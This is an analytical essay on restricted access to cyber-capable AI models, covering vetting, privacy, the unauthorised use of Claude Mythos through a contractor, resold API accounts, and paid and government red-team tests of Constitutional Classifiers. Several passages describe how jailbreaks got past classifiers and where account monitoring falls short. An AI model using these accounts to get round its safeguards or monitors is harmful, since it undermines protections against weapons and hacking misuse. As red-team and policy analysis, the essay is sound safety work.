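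The US government did not apply its access rules in a way outsiders could follow, although an elected government has a better claim than a company to make rules for the public. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber on 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still blocked. OpenAI's model scored 85.6% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Axios could not establish why the government treated the models differently, and neither the White House nor OpenAI answered its questions. Some of the president's allies were publicly blaming Anthropic's chief executive for the extra scrutiny, and without published criteria outsiders could not check whether that affected the outcome.

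Shevlane wanted governments or independent bodies to set standards. The episode doesn't refute that proposal, but it shows that moving the decision to a government isn't enough. The government would also have to publish its criteria, give reasons for its decisions and hear appeals. Even then, it would be accountable to its own citizens and not to, for example, a Brazilian laboratory that depends on an American model.

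### Applicants who are harder to vet

Vetting favours people whose work is easy to document. A security company has a business registration, a work email domain and somebody who can sign on its behalf, while an equally skilled independent researcher may have none of these. By November, as described above, individuals could apply only for the lower of OpenAI's two current tiers.

The organisations known to have gained access in 2026 were mostly large companies and public bodies in rich countries. Tech Times' *OpenAI GPT-5.5-Cyber Reaches EU* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI was opening GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted European defenders, businesses, governments and EU institutions. Anthropic opened Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, around the same time. Later that month, according to Axios, OpenAI expanded its partnerships with organisations in the EU and in Australia, Canada,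 France, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. That list included no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia, although this doesn't prove that OpenAI rejected anyone there.

These reports name the organisations that got access but not the applicants that were rejected, so they can't show how unequal the vetting was. An overall rejection rate wouldn't show it either. Suppose 900 legitimate companies and 100 legitimate independent researchers apply, and the check wrongly rejects 5% of the companies and 40% of the researchers. The overall rate is only 8.5%, but an independent researcher is eight times as likely as a company to be wrongly rejected. A provider that wanted to answer this objection could publish its rejection rates by country and type of applicant.

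The best reply is that providers can make vetting fairer without abandoning it. A university or professional association could vouch for people who lack the usual documents. Gomes proposes that regional organisations such as the African Union and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, run the checks on AI hardware so that rich countries don't control them all. They could also vouch for users. Adding organisations that can approve people would cost money and give attackers more organisations to deceive.

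Publishing a model wouldn't make access equal either. Gomes expects organisations without specialised chips to download smaller versions, so a well-equipped company or attacker would still get more from the same release. He cites an estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, but lower prices for a foreign company's API don't make a country less dependent on that company.

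The harm from unequal access depends on what the provider restricts. A clinic that wants to translate patient leaflets loses nothing if it can't get help writing attack code. The loss is greater in cybersecurity, because attackers can target a hospital in any country, and a hospital without access has to wait for others to find and fix the flaws in its software.

### What vetting reveals about users

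Vetting also creates records. The provider or its contractor may hold a copy of a user's passport, and the provider may also keep her questions. Those questions can reveal a virologist's unpublished experiment, or which of a security analyst's company servers are still exposed. A thief who stole the logs could get a list of unrepaired flaws and the names of the people responsible for them, and a government that demanded the logs could find out what individual researchers were working on.

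A downloaded model avoids this, since a hospital can run it on its own computers without sending anything to the developer. Defenders of restricted access can reply that the hospital may still use such a model for most of its work and send only the restricted questions to a provider, but those questions are often the most sensitive.

Shevlane argues that a provider can monitor use while preserving privacy. He gives the example of a sniffer dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is inside. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, described earlier, works on this principle. A provider could protect users' identities in the same way, by asking a certifying body to confirm that a user is qualified without sharing the user's name.

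Both methods give up some security, because a provider has trouble checking an alert about a conversation it can't read, and users have less reason to fear being traced if the provider doesn't know their names. The certifying body could keep users' names and disclose them only after a serious alert, but then users would have to trust that body. Shevlane himself lists users' privacy among the open questions about structured access.

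### Tying openness to demonstrated safety

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, take a position between critics and defenders of restricted access. In *Beyond the Binary*, they propose that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models could remain freely downloadable. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would clearly benefit science, its developer could let approved researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. Other researchers could use the model in a controlled environment without getting the weights. If no form of release is safe, they think the developer shouldn't release the model.

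The proposal partly answers the objection about inequality, because it restricts only the models that need it. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense because nobody can recall published weights. But if approved researchers can download a model, they can also pass on copies, a problem that Shevlane identified. A developer could require researchers to meet security standards, as biobanks do, but a single leak would undo the restriction, so the controlled environment is safer.

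Demonstrating safety is also difficult. Özcan and colleagues compare two 2025 reports on AI and biological weapons. The American National Academies studied specialised biological design tools, such as those for proteins, and found that these couldn't yet produce a pandemic pathogen by themselves. The research organisation RAND studied general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level in biology. Both concluded that creating a biological weapon still took substantial expertise, but they disagreed about how urgent the risk was. A developer could therefore reach different decisions depending on which experts it asked and which kind of system they had in mind.

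Testing only the version the developer plans to publish wouldn't be enough, because users can change it. Özcan and colleagues note that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change. A useful test would also have to include deliberately altered versions.

Developers also apply different standards. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4 might give dangerous help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and kept its weights private. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of an updated R1 model, which in July 2025 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous. Outsiders couldn't tell, because Anthropic hadn't disclosed its tests and thresholds, and there was no common standard to apply to both models.

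Özcan and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to develop that standard with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They accept that some future models may be unsafe at any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without them. They consider this responsible, especially if governments, safety institutes and technical experts in many countries agree on it. But governments didn't reach a common approach to the safety of advanced models at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The summit's declaration endorsed open-source AI without distinguishing advanced models from others, and neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed it.

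## Whether identity checks and gates keep the wrong users out

Supporters and critics of restricted access disagree partly about how well it works. Controls on a hosted model can fail when the wrong person gets an account, for instance with a forged passport or a borrowed password. They can also fail when an approved user misuses an account, such as a security analyst who uses it to break into a former employer's servers, or when someone with an ordinary account finds a jailbreak that bypasses the safeguards.

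Developers have published the results of thousands of hours of attempts to jailbreak their safeguards. There is much less evidence on false identities and on misuse by approved users, and it comes mostly from incidents that became public.

### A good check with few attackers to find

An identity check has to pick out a few attackers from many legitimate users. Suppose 1,000,000 people apply to a trusted access programme, 100 of them are malicious, and the check rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 2% of the legitimate ones.

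| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Apply | 100 | 999,900 |
| Rejected | 95 | 19,998 |
| Admitted | 5 | 979,902 |

The check lowers the share of attackers from one in 10,000 applicants to about one in 196,000 users. But it also turns away about 210 legitimate people for every attacker it stops. A rejected applicant therefore has less than a 0.5% chance of being malicious, so a provider would be wrong to treat a rejection as evidence of bad intent, for example by passing the applicant's name to other companies.

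A stricter check might reject 99% of attackers and 5% of legitimate users. It would admit one attacker instead of five, but it would refuse 49,995 legitimate users. The increase in refusals is about 7,500 legitimate users for each additional attacker stopped. That tradeoff may be reasonable if a single attacker could start an epidemic, but probably not if the model only saves a hacker a few days' work.

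These figures are invented, and a provider would have trouble replacing them with real ones. It can learn about wrongful rejections from appeals, but it doesn't know how many attackers applied or how many got through.

### How outsiders reached Claude Mythos

In the best-known failure of a restricted programme, the outsiders never applied for access. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview regularly. Anthropic had restricted the model to the partners in Project Glasswing. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) dates the group's access to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the programme. (CISA is the American government's cybersecurity agency.)

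The group got access to Mythos with the help of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. According to TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'*, this person had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work. The group then guessed where Mythos was hosted, partly from information leaked from Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI. So unvetted people got an advanced model without a forged ID or a jailbreak, because someone with legitimate access misused it.

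The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used Mythos for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, rather than for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the group stuck to simple tasks so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. If that is right, a monitor that looked for hacking requests would have found nothing. The case therefore doesn't show whether Anthropic would have caught a criminal who used the same route to search for software flaws. A criminal would have given the monitors more to detect, but might have needed only a few hours.

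Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access extended beyond that environment or affected its own systems. It did not say in the statement whether it had noticed anything before Bloomberg asked, or whether other people had used the same route.

The Next Web reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that the group could use Mythos. What the group reportedly did with the model and its reported access to other unreleased Anthropic models are less well supported. Both reports rely on a person whom Bloomberg did not name and on documents that Bloomberg viewed, and Anthropic has not confirmed either one.

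In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, said a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the roughly 40 partner companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports him. If 3,000 people each have a one-in-3,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 63%. Lindner also said that China had already breached the model, but he was speculating based on a hobbyist group's success in doing so.

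Anthropic chose its partners carefully, and nothing in the reports suggests that it approved the wrong company. Access was still vulnerable because approving an organisation gives its staff access, and a developer's own contractors need access too. A provider can reduce this risk by giving each contractor access only to the models their job requires and by watching for log-ins from unfamiliar places. Monitoring log-ins is useful because it doesn't depend on what the intruder types.

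### Accounts for sale

An outsider can also buy access from somebody who already has it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* describes an investigation by Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. She found proxy services in China that resell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Customers send their questions to the proxy, which passes them on through accounts it controls. The operators keep prices low partly by using stolen credentials and partly by answering with a different model from the one they advertise. They also collect the questions and answers to sell as training data.

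Resale defeats even an accurate identity check, because Anthropic may know who opened an account but not who is using it. But resold accounts have drawbacks for an attacker, who can't be sure which model is answering and has to reveal the plan to a reseller who sells users' conversations.

Qian's investigation covered ordinary access to Claude, so it doesn't show that anyone can buy an account with reduced safeguards. Such accounts would be much more valuable to an attacker, but there are fewer of them, so a provider can watch them more closely. OpenAI's requirement for a hardware-backed passkey should also make its vetted accounts harder to sell, since the seller would have to hand over the physical key or log in for the buyer.

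### How classifiers have done against paid attackers

Most people with an account get the ordinary safeguards, so it matters how well these hold. The most detailed public tests concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built them:

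1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the system should permit and restrict. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for instance, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for every category on the list.
3. Software produces more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
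4. The researchers train two classifiers on the results. One reads the user's request. The other scores the answer while the model is writing it, and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high.

When a new danger appears, the researchers can change the list and generate new examples, which is quicker than collecting real ones.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (plausible range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports submitted succeeded on all ten questions, although nine succeeded on more than six.

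The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product. The test also uncovered an error in the software around the classifier that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it on software-generated jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the success rate of these attacks against Claude from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, a change too small to distinguish from chance, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

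The 86% figure comes from a selected set of generated attacks, so it doesn't measure the chance that an attacker beats Claude's refusal training. On a sample of attacks written by human participants, refusal training alone let through about 14%, and the prototype's two classifiers reduced that to 0.5%. The gap between 86% and 14% is mostly due to the choice of attacks. The researchers kept only generated attacks that worked on a model without safeguards, whereas many human participants had reworded the questions so much that even an unprotected model rarely gave a harmful answer. The two tests also defined success differently. Each success rate applies to a particular collection of attacks, and future attacks may differ from those tested.

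Sharma and colleagues also estimated how far partial success would get an attacker. Their best participant got fully detailed answers to six questions out of ten. If an attacker has a 60% chance at each step of a ten-step process, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting full details for all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes only one try at each step. With two independent tries, the chance rises to 84% for each step and about 17% for all ten. The safeguards therefore help much more if the provider notices repeated attempts.

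### A public contest and a second generation

In February 2025, Anthropic put a version of the system online for a week and invited the public to break it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

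Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to see if they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have fixed weaknesses and investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers. A real attack could be easier in other respects, because an attacker isn't limited to a week and can keep a working jailbreak secret instead of claiming a prize for it.

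Later tests revealed a weakness in the design. The classifiers examined requests and answers separately, so attackers could spread a harmful request through harmless material, or have the model answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with one that reads both sides of the conversation. To save money, they added a cheap first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. In the final version, this stage is a probe of the kind described earlier, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic.

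The researchers paid people to attack each version. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got useful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in ordinary use | Added cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
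| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is that the final version needs less extra computing. Anthropic puts the figure at roughly 1%, so a provider no longer has much financial reason to leave such a system off. Refusals also fell. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the drop is about a third when measured against the older design in the table.

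The evidence that the final version is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table, because testers found only one high-risk jailbreak in it. If it were no better than the older design, we would expect about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and how they rewarded testers over time.

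In 1,736 hours, the paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the final version. They also found none for the two-stage version, but outside experts found one using automated tools and considerable effort. Whether a test finds a universal jailbreak therefore depends partly on who takes part.

Even a successful jailbreak may be less useful than it looks, because disguising a conversation tends to make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, two such attacks lowered its score from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A novice who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would have trouble using a model this unreliable. But the difference between the two attacks suggests that a better one might reduce accuracy less.

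### Government testers

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested developers' safeguards with much more help than an ordinary attacker would have.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found several universal jailbreaks in its classifiers, some of which relied on disguised text. One jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure the system instead of fixing the single fault. The testers also wrote software that gradually turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one. Anthropic had given them unprotected versions of its models, details of the safeguards and the classifiers' scores, so they could see how close each attempt came. These results show what a skilled team can do with inside information, but they are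 weak evidence of how often outsiders succeed.

Testers also found ways around OpenAI's safeguards. VentureBeat reports that before the launch of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks. Sixteen of those attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and red teams found seven universal exploits in total. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports from UK AISI, covering both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Some of the vulnerabilities came from how OpenAI had configured the product, which let harmful material pass in or out without any classifier checking it.

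UK AISI judged that the safeguards became substantially stronger during the work. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak required sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of alerts. UK AISI concluded that monitoring would probably catch an attacker who tried this, and that the attacker would eventually lose the account. This is the best argument for combining classifiers with control over accounts, because the attacker has to experiment and each failed experiment leaves a record. But UK AISI's conclusion is a prediction, because OpenAI had switched off account bans to let the testers work. An attacker who controls many accounts, as the operators of the Chinese proxies do, could spread the experiments among them.

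CAISI found that a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer ChatGPT Agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Identity checks would not have prevented this, because the user was genuine and had logged in properly. An approved account that works through an agent therefore needs protection after log-in as well as during it.

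Most of what is public about these tests comes from the companies, which chose what to disclose. NIST, the American standards agency that includes CAISI, has confirmed that the testers identified security issues at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but it refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Rozen and Godoy report that the American programme has since expanded to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, and that OpenAI was working with CAISI to test GPT-5.5-Cyber. A test of that model could be especially informative because OpenAI offers it to vetted users with fewer refusals, whereas the earlier tests concerned safeguards for the general public.

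### Catching misuse after it has begun

If an attacker gets past the identity check and the classifiers, the provider can still close the account after noticing a pattern in its activity. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities by distillation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

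If Anthropic is right, it connected thousands of accounts that were meant to look unrelated, which no check on a single applicant could have done. But the sign-up checks had let those accounts through, and the developers already had 16 million answers by the time Anthropic accused them.

The harm from late detection depends on the kind of misuse. Distillation requires many answers from the model, so a provider that finds the accounts halfway through still prevents much of the copying. Someone who wants to break into a server may need only one good answer, and the break-in may be over by the time a reviewer reads the log. Late detection can still help identify the attacker, but only if the account can be traced to a real person.

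Monitoring has the same problem as the identity check, because attackers are a tiny share of users. In the earlier example, the programme admitted 5 attackers and 979,902 legitimate users. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the attackers and only 0.1% of the legitimate users. It would flag four or five attackers and about 980 legitimate users, more than 200 for each attacker. A provider that banned everyone flagged would mostly ban innocent people. If staff reviewed each case first, an attacker could keep using the model until staff reached their case.

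Approved users are the hardest to monitor in this way because their legitimate work looks like an attack. A security analyst testing her employer's servers and a colleague planning to rob that employer may both ask for working attack code. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need to know who owns the servers and whether the owner agreed to the work. The classifier tests described above don't address this problem, because a dishonest analyst who already has reduced safeguards doesn't need a jailbreak.

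### Attackers who leave no record

Reports of closed accounts include only the misuse that the provider found. A provider that reports banning 100 malicious users has missed about 11 others if its monitoring catches 90% of such users, and 900 if it catches 10%. A rise in bans could mean that more people were attacking or that the provider had become better at finding them.

A provider could get a better estimate by hiring testers to pose as attackers without telling its reviewers. Some would apply with false documents, and others would misuse approved accounts in harmless ways. If the reviewers caught 60 out of 100, the provider could roughly estimate how many real attackers of the same kind it was missing. Clymer and colleagues proposed something similar, a team that would measure how long it takes to get a new account past an identity check. The estimate would not cover methods the testers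 hadn't thought of, and they could easily have missed the Mythos group's route through a contractor.

Deterrence is harder to measure than detection. Someone who leaves when asked for a passport never applies, so the provider has no application to count. If applications fall by a fifth after a provider introduces the check, some of the missing people may be attackers, but others may be researchers who don't want to hand over their documents. The provider could survey the legitimate users who left, but it couldn't expect honest answers from the attackers. Some attackers may also have switched to another company's model or to one they could download.

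## Whether restrictions matter once similar models can be downloaded

A restriction on a hosted model does little against an attacker who can download another model that gives the same help. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai announced an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Z.ai said the model was almost as good at cybersecurity as the best publicly available models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, a criminal whom OpenAI refuses could use GLM-5.3 instead. OpenAI's refusal still helps if its model is much better, if the criminal can't run GLM-5.3, or if defenders have already used OpenAI's model to repair their software.

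### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were four months behind on average between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better.

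The estimated lag depends on what counts as significantly better. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot published on 20 April, scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). Each score could be wrong by several points, so Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from resampled test results and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. This test is lenient, and the average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher. Epoch AI adds that even its own figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models.

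A more recent estimate puts open-weight models about three months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different combined index and identified when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag is always shortest on the day of a release and grows until the next one, so a developer that announces at release how close it has come is describing the lag at its shortest.

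Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open-weight models trail closed models by 4.4 months, based on the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla calculated that the task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long as open-weight models can. When closed models can do 12-hour tasks, open-weight models can do tasks of about seven hours.

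The UK AI Security Institute measured the lag in hacking ability directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which covers two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The testers gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. The easiest needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest needed over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, and V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

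UK AISI also used The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has few such networks. UK AISI had previously measured lags of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

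UK AISI warns against applying these results to other capabilities. A four-month lag in hacking doesn't mean open-weight models are four months behind in virology. Lags do differ between subjects, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. UK AISI also declined to predict how soon open-weight models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April.

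A downloadable model can be three months behind the leading models on average and much further behind in the ability that a provider is trying to restrict. Raschka's index puts Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, 95 days behind when its weights came out. But when UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine, it scored 32%. The Decoder gives the average for the leading American models as 76.2%. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the leading models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

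GLM-5.3 then closed part of this gap. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). That put it six to seven months behind, although some of the scores come from only a few tests. Mythos Preview scored 165, and no downloadable model had matched it on this measure more than six months after Anthropic gave Mythos to its Glasswing partners.

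| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Attacks on a simulated network, GLM-5.2 only | Nearly 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | Cybersecurity benchmarks combined | 6 to 7 months |
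| Raschka | December 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 3 months |

Some tests suggest a smaller gap in cybersecurity. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, describes a test by the evaluation company Vals on two simulated networks. GPT-6 Sol, used through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, achieved about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to go through one company's network to reach another's (27 of 31 objectives against 21). The test gives reason to doubt that Daybreak Blue, which includes GPT-6 Sol, keeps much from attackers, but it is little evidence about the more restricted GPT-6 Cyber.

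Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a November test in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws that a security company had planted in web applications, more than any closed model in the test. But the closed models came only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic, and every model ran inside the security company's own attack software, which may have narrowed the differences between them. Finding planted flaws in a website is also easier to automate than a long attack. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the research firm Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

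These measurements put the lag at roughly three to seven months, and the longest figures in the table come from cybersecurity tests.

### Having the file and being able to use it

Some models that anyone can download are too large for most people to run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's suggested set-up for serving the model uses at least 64 AI processors. Tom's Hardware reports that, on the index Mozilla uses, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the highest-scoring model, and the best that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below it. A criminal with a good home computer is therefore further behind than the published lags suggest. But a state agency or a well-funded gang can buy or rent the machines, and anyone can pay a hosting company to run an open-weight model for them. That company could check its customers,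 but it has no duty to apply the rules of OpenAI or Anthropic.

Downloadable models can be less reliable than closed ones, but attackers can make up for this with repeated attempts if each one is cheaper. In the Vals test, an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, against $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models managed six or seven. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, though, and on a real network the early failures might alert the defenders.

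Restricting an ability makes less sense once models that have it are easy to download, because the restriction then mostly affects people who follow the rules. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, summarising an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was attacked, it asked leading closed models for help and their safeguards blocked the requests. It used a GLM model from Z.ai for its defence instead. A provider could avoid this by relaxing its restrictions as open-weight models catch up and keeping the strict ones for abilities that no downloadable model has yet. OpenAI's November terms had a similar effect, since Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol.

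A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can also delay their release. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners, along with a service for scanning code for flaws. This gives defenders some of the advantage that Project Glasswing does, but only until the weights are published.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a restricted model discovers a new class of software flaw, such as a mistake that many programs make when they open image files. Events might unfold like this:

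1. On day 0, vetted defenders start using the model to search for the flaw.
2. On day 90, the maintainers of the affected programs publish their fixes.
3. After that, users install the fixes gradually. Among quick updaters, half of the remaining vulnerable systems get the fix every 30 days. Among slow updaters, such as hospitals with old equipment, this takes 120 days.
4. Some time later, an open-weight model that can find the same flaw becomes available.

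If the open-weight model arrives on day *L*, the fixes come out on day *F*, and the number of vulnerable systems halves every *H* days, the share still vulnerable when the model arrives is

2^(−(*L* − *F*)/*H*)

as long as *L* is later than *F*. Before the fixes come out, every system is vulnerable. These are the results for a lag of 64 days, which was Kimi K3.1 Pro's on its release, and for lags of about four and seven months:

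| Open-weight model arrives | Quick updaters, fixes on day 90 | Slow updaters, fixes on day 90 | Quick updaters, fixes on day 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 64 | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Day 120 | 50% | 84% | 18% |
| Day 210 | 6% | 50% | 2% |

The invented figures show why people can agree on the lag and still disagree about its value. A seven-month lag protects most quick updaters but only half of the slow ones, and a 64-day lag protects nobody if the fixes take 90 days. Only the difference between *L* and *F* matters, so publishing the fixes a month sooner helps exactly as much as keeping the ability from attackers for another month. Speeding up the fixes by paying for more maintainers may be easier.

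The example overstates the benefit of restricted access in one respect. Skilled attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw, so on day 90 they may start attacking users who are slow to update, without waiting for an open-weight model.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) provides some evidence of what defenders do with early access. It counts the software flaws disclosed each month from October 2025 to September 2026 by 13 companies in Project Glasswing, the 12 launch partners and IBM. It compares them with 267 Chinese companies, which could not join because Anthropic bars Chinese entities from using its models. The method removes growth that both groups share. For example, if disclosures tripled at the Glasswing companies and doubled at the Chinese ones, the estimated effect of access would be a 50% increase. The estimate is right only if disclosures would have grown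 at the same rate in both groups without access.

According to a summary of the results reproduced by Mediafax, the increase in disclosed flaws was about 120%, or roughly 36 extra flaws per company each month on a base of 29. When the comparison is with 26 large companies outside China, the increase falls to about 40%. Independent researchers who had been looking for flaws in the Glasswing companies' products also switched to other companies' software. If they switched to the 26 comparison companies, that would raise the group's count and make the effect of Mythos look smaller. Both estimates suggest that the Glasswing companies used their head start. But the study counts disclosed flaws, and customers are safer only once they have installed the fixes.

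A delay is worth less when no quick remedy exists, as can happen with encryption. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that a research version of Claude found new methods that a future quantum computer could use against two encryption standards. The methods pose no immediate threat, but officials take such attacks seriously because someone could collect encrypted data today and still do damage by decrypting it in ten years. If a model discovered a practical attack, a few months' warning would let companies change how they encrypt new messages but would not protect messages that an attacker had already copied.

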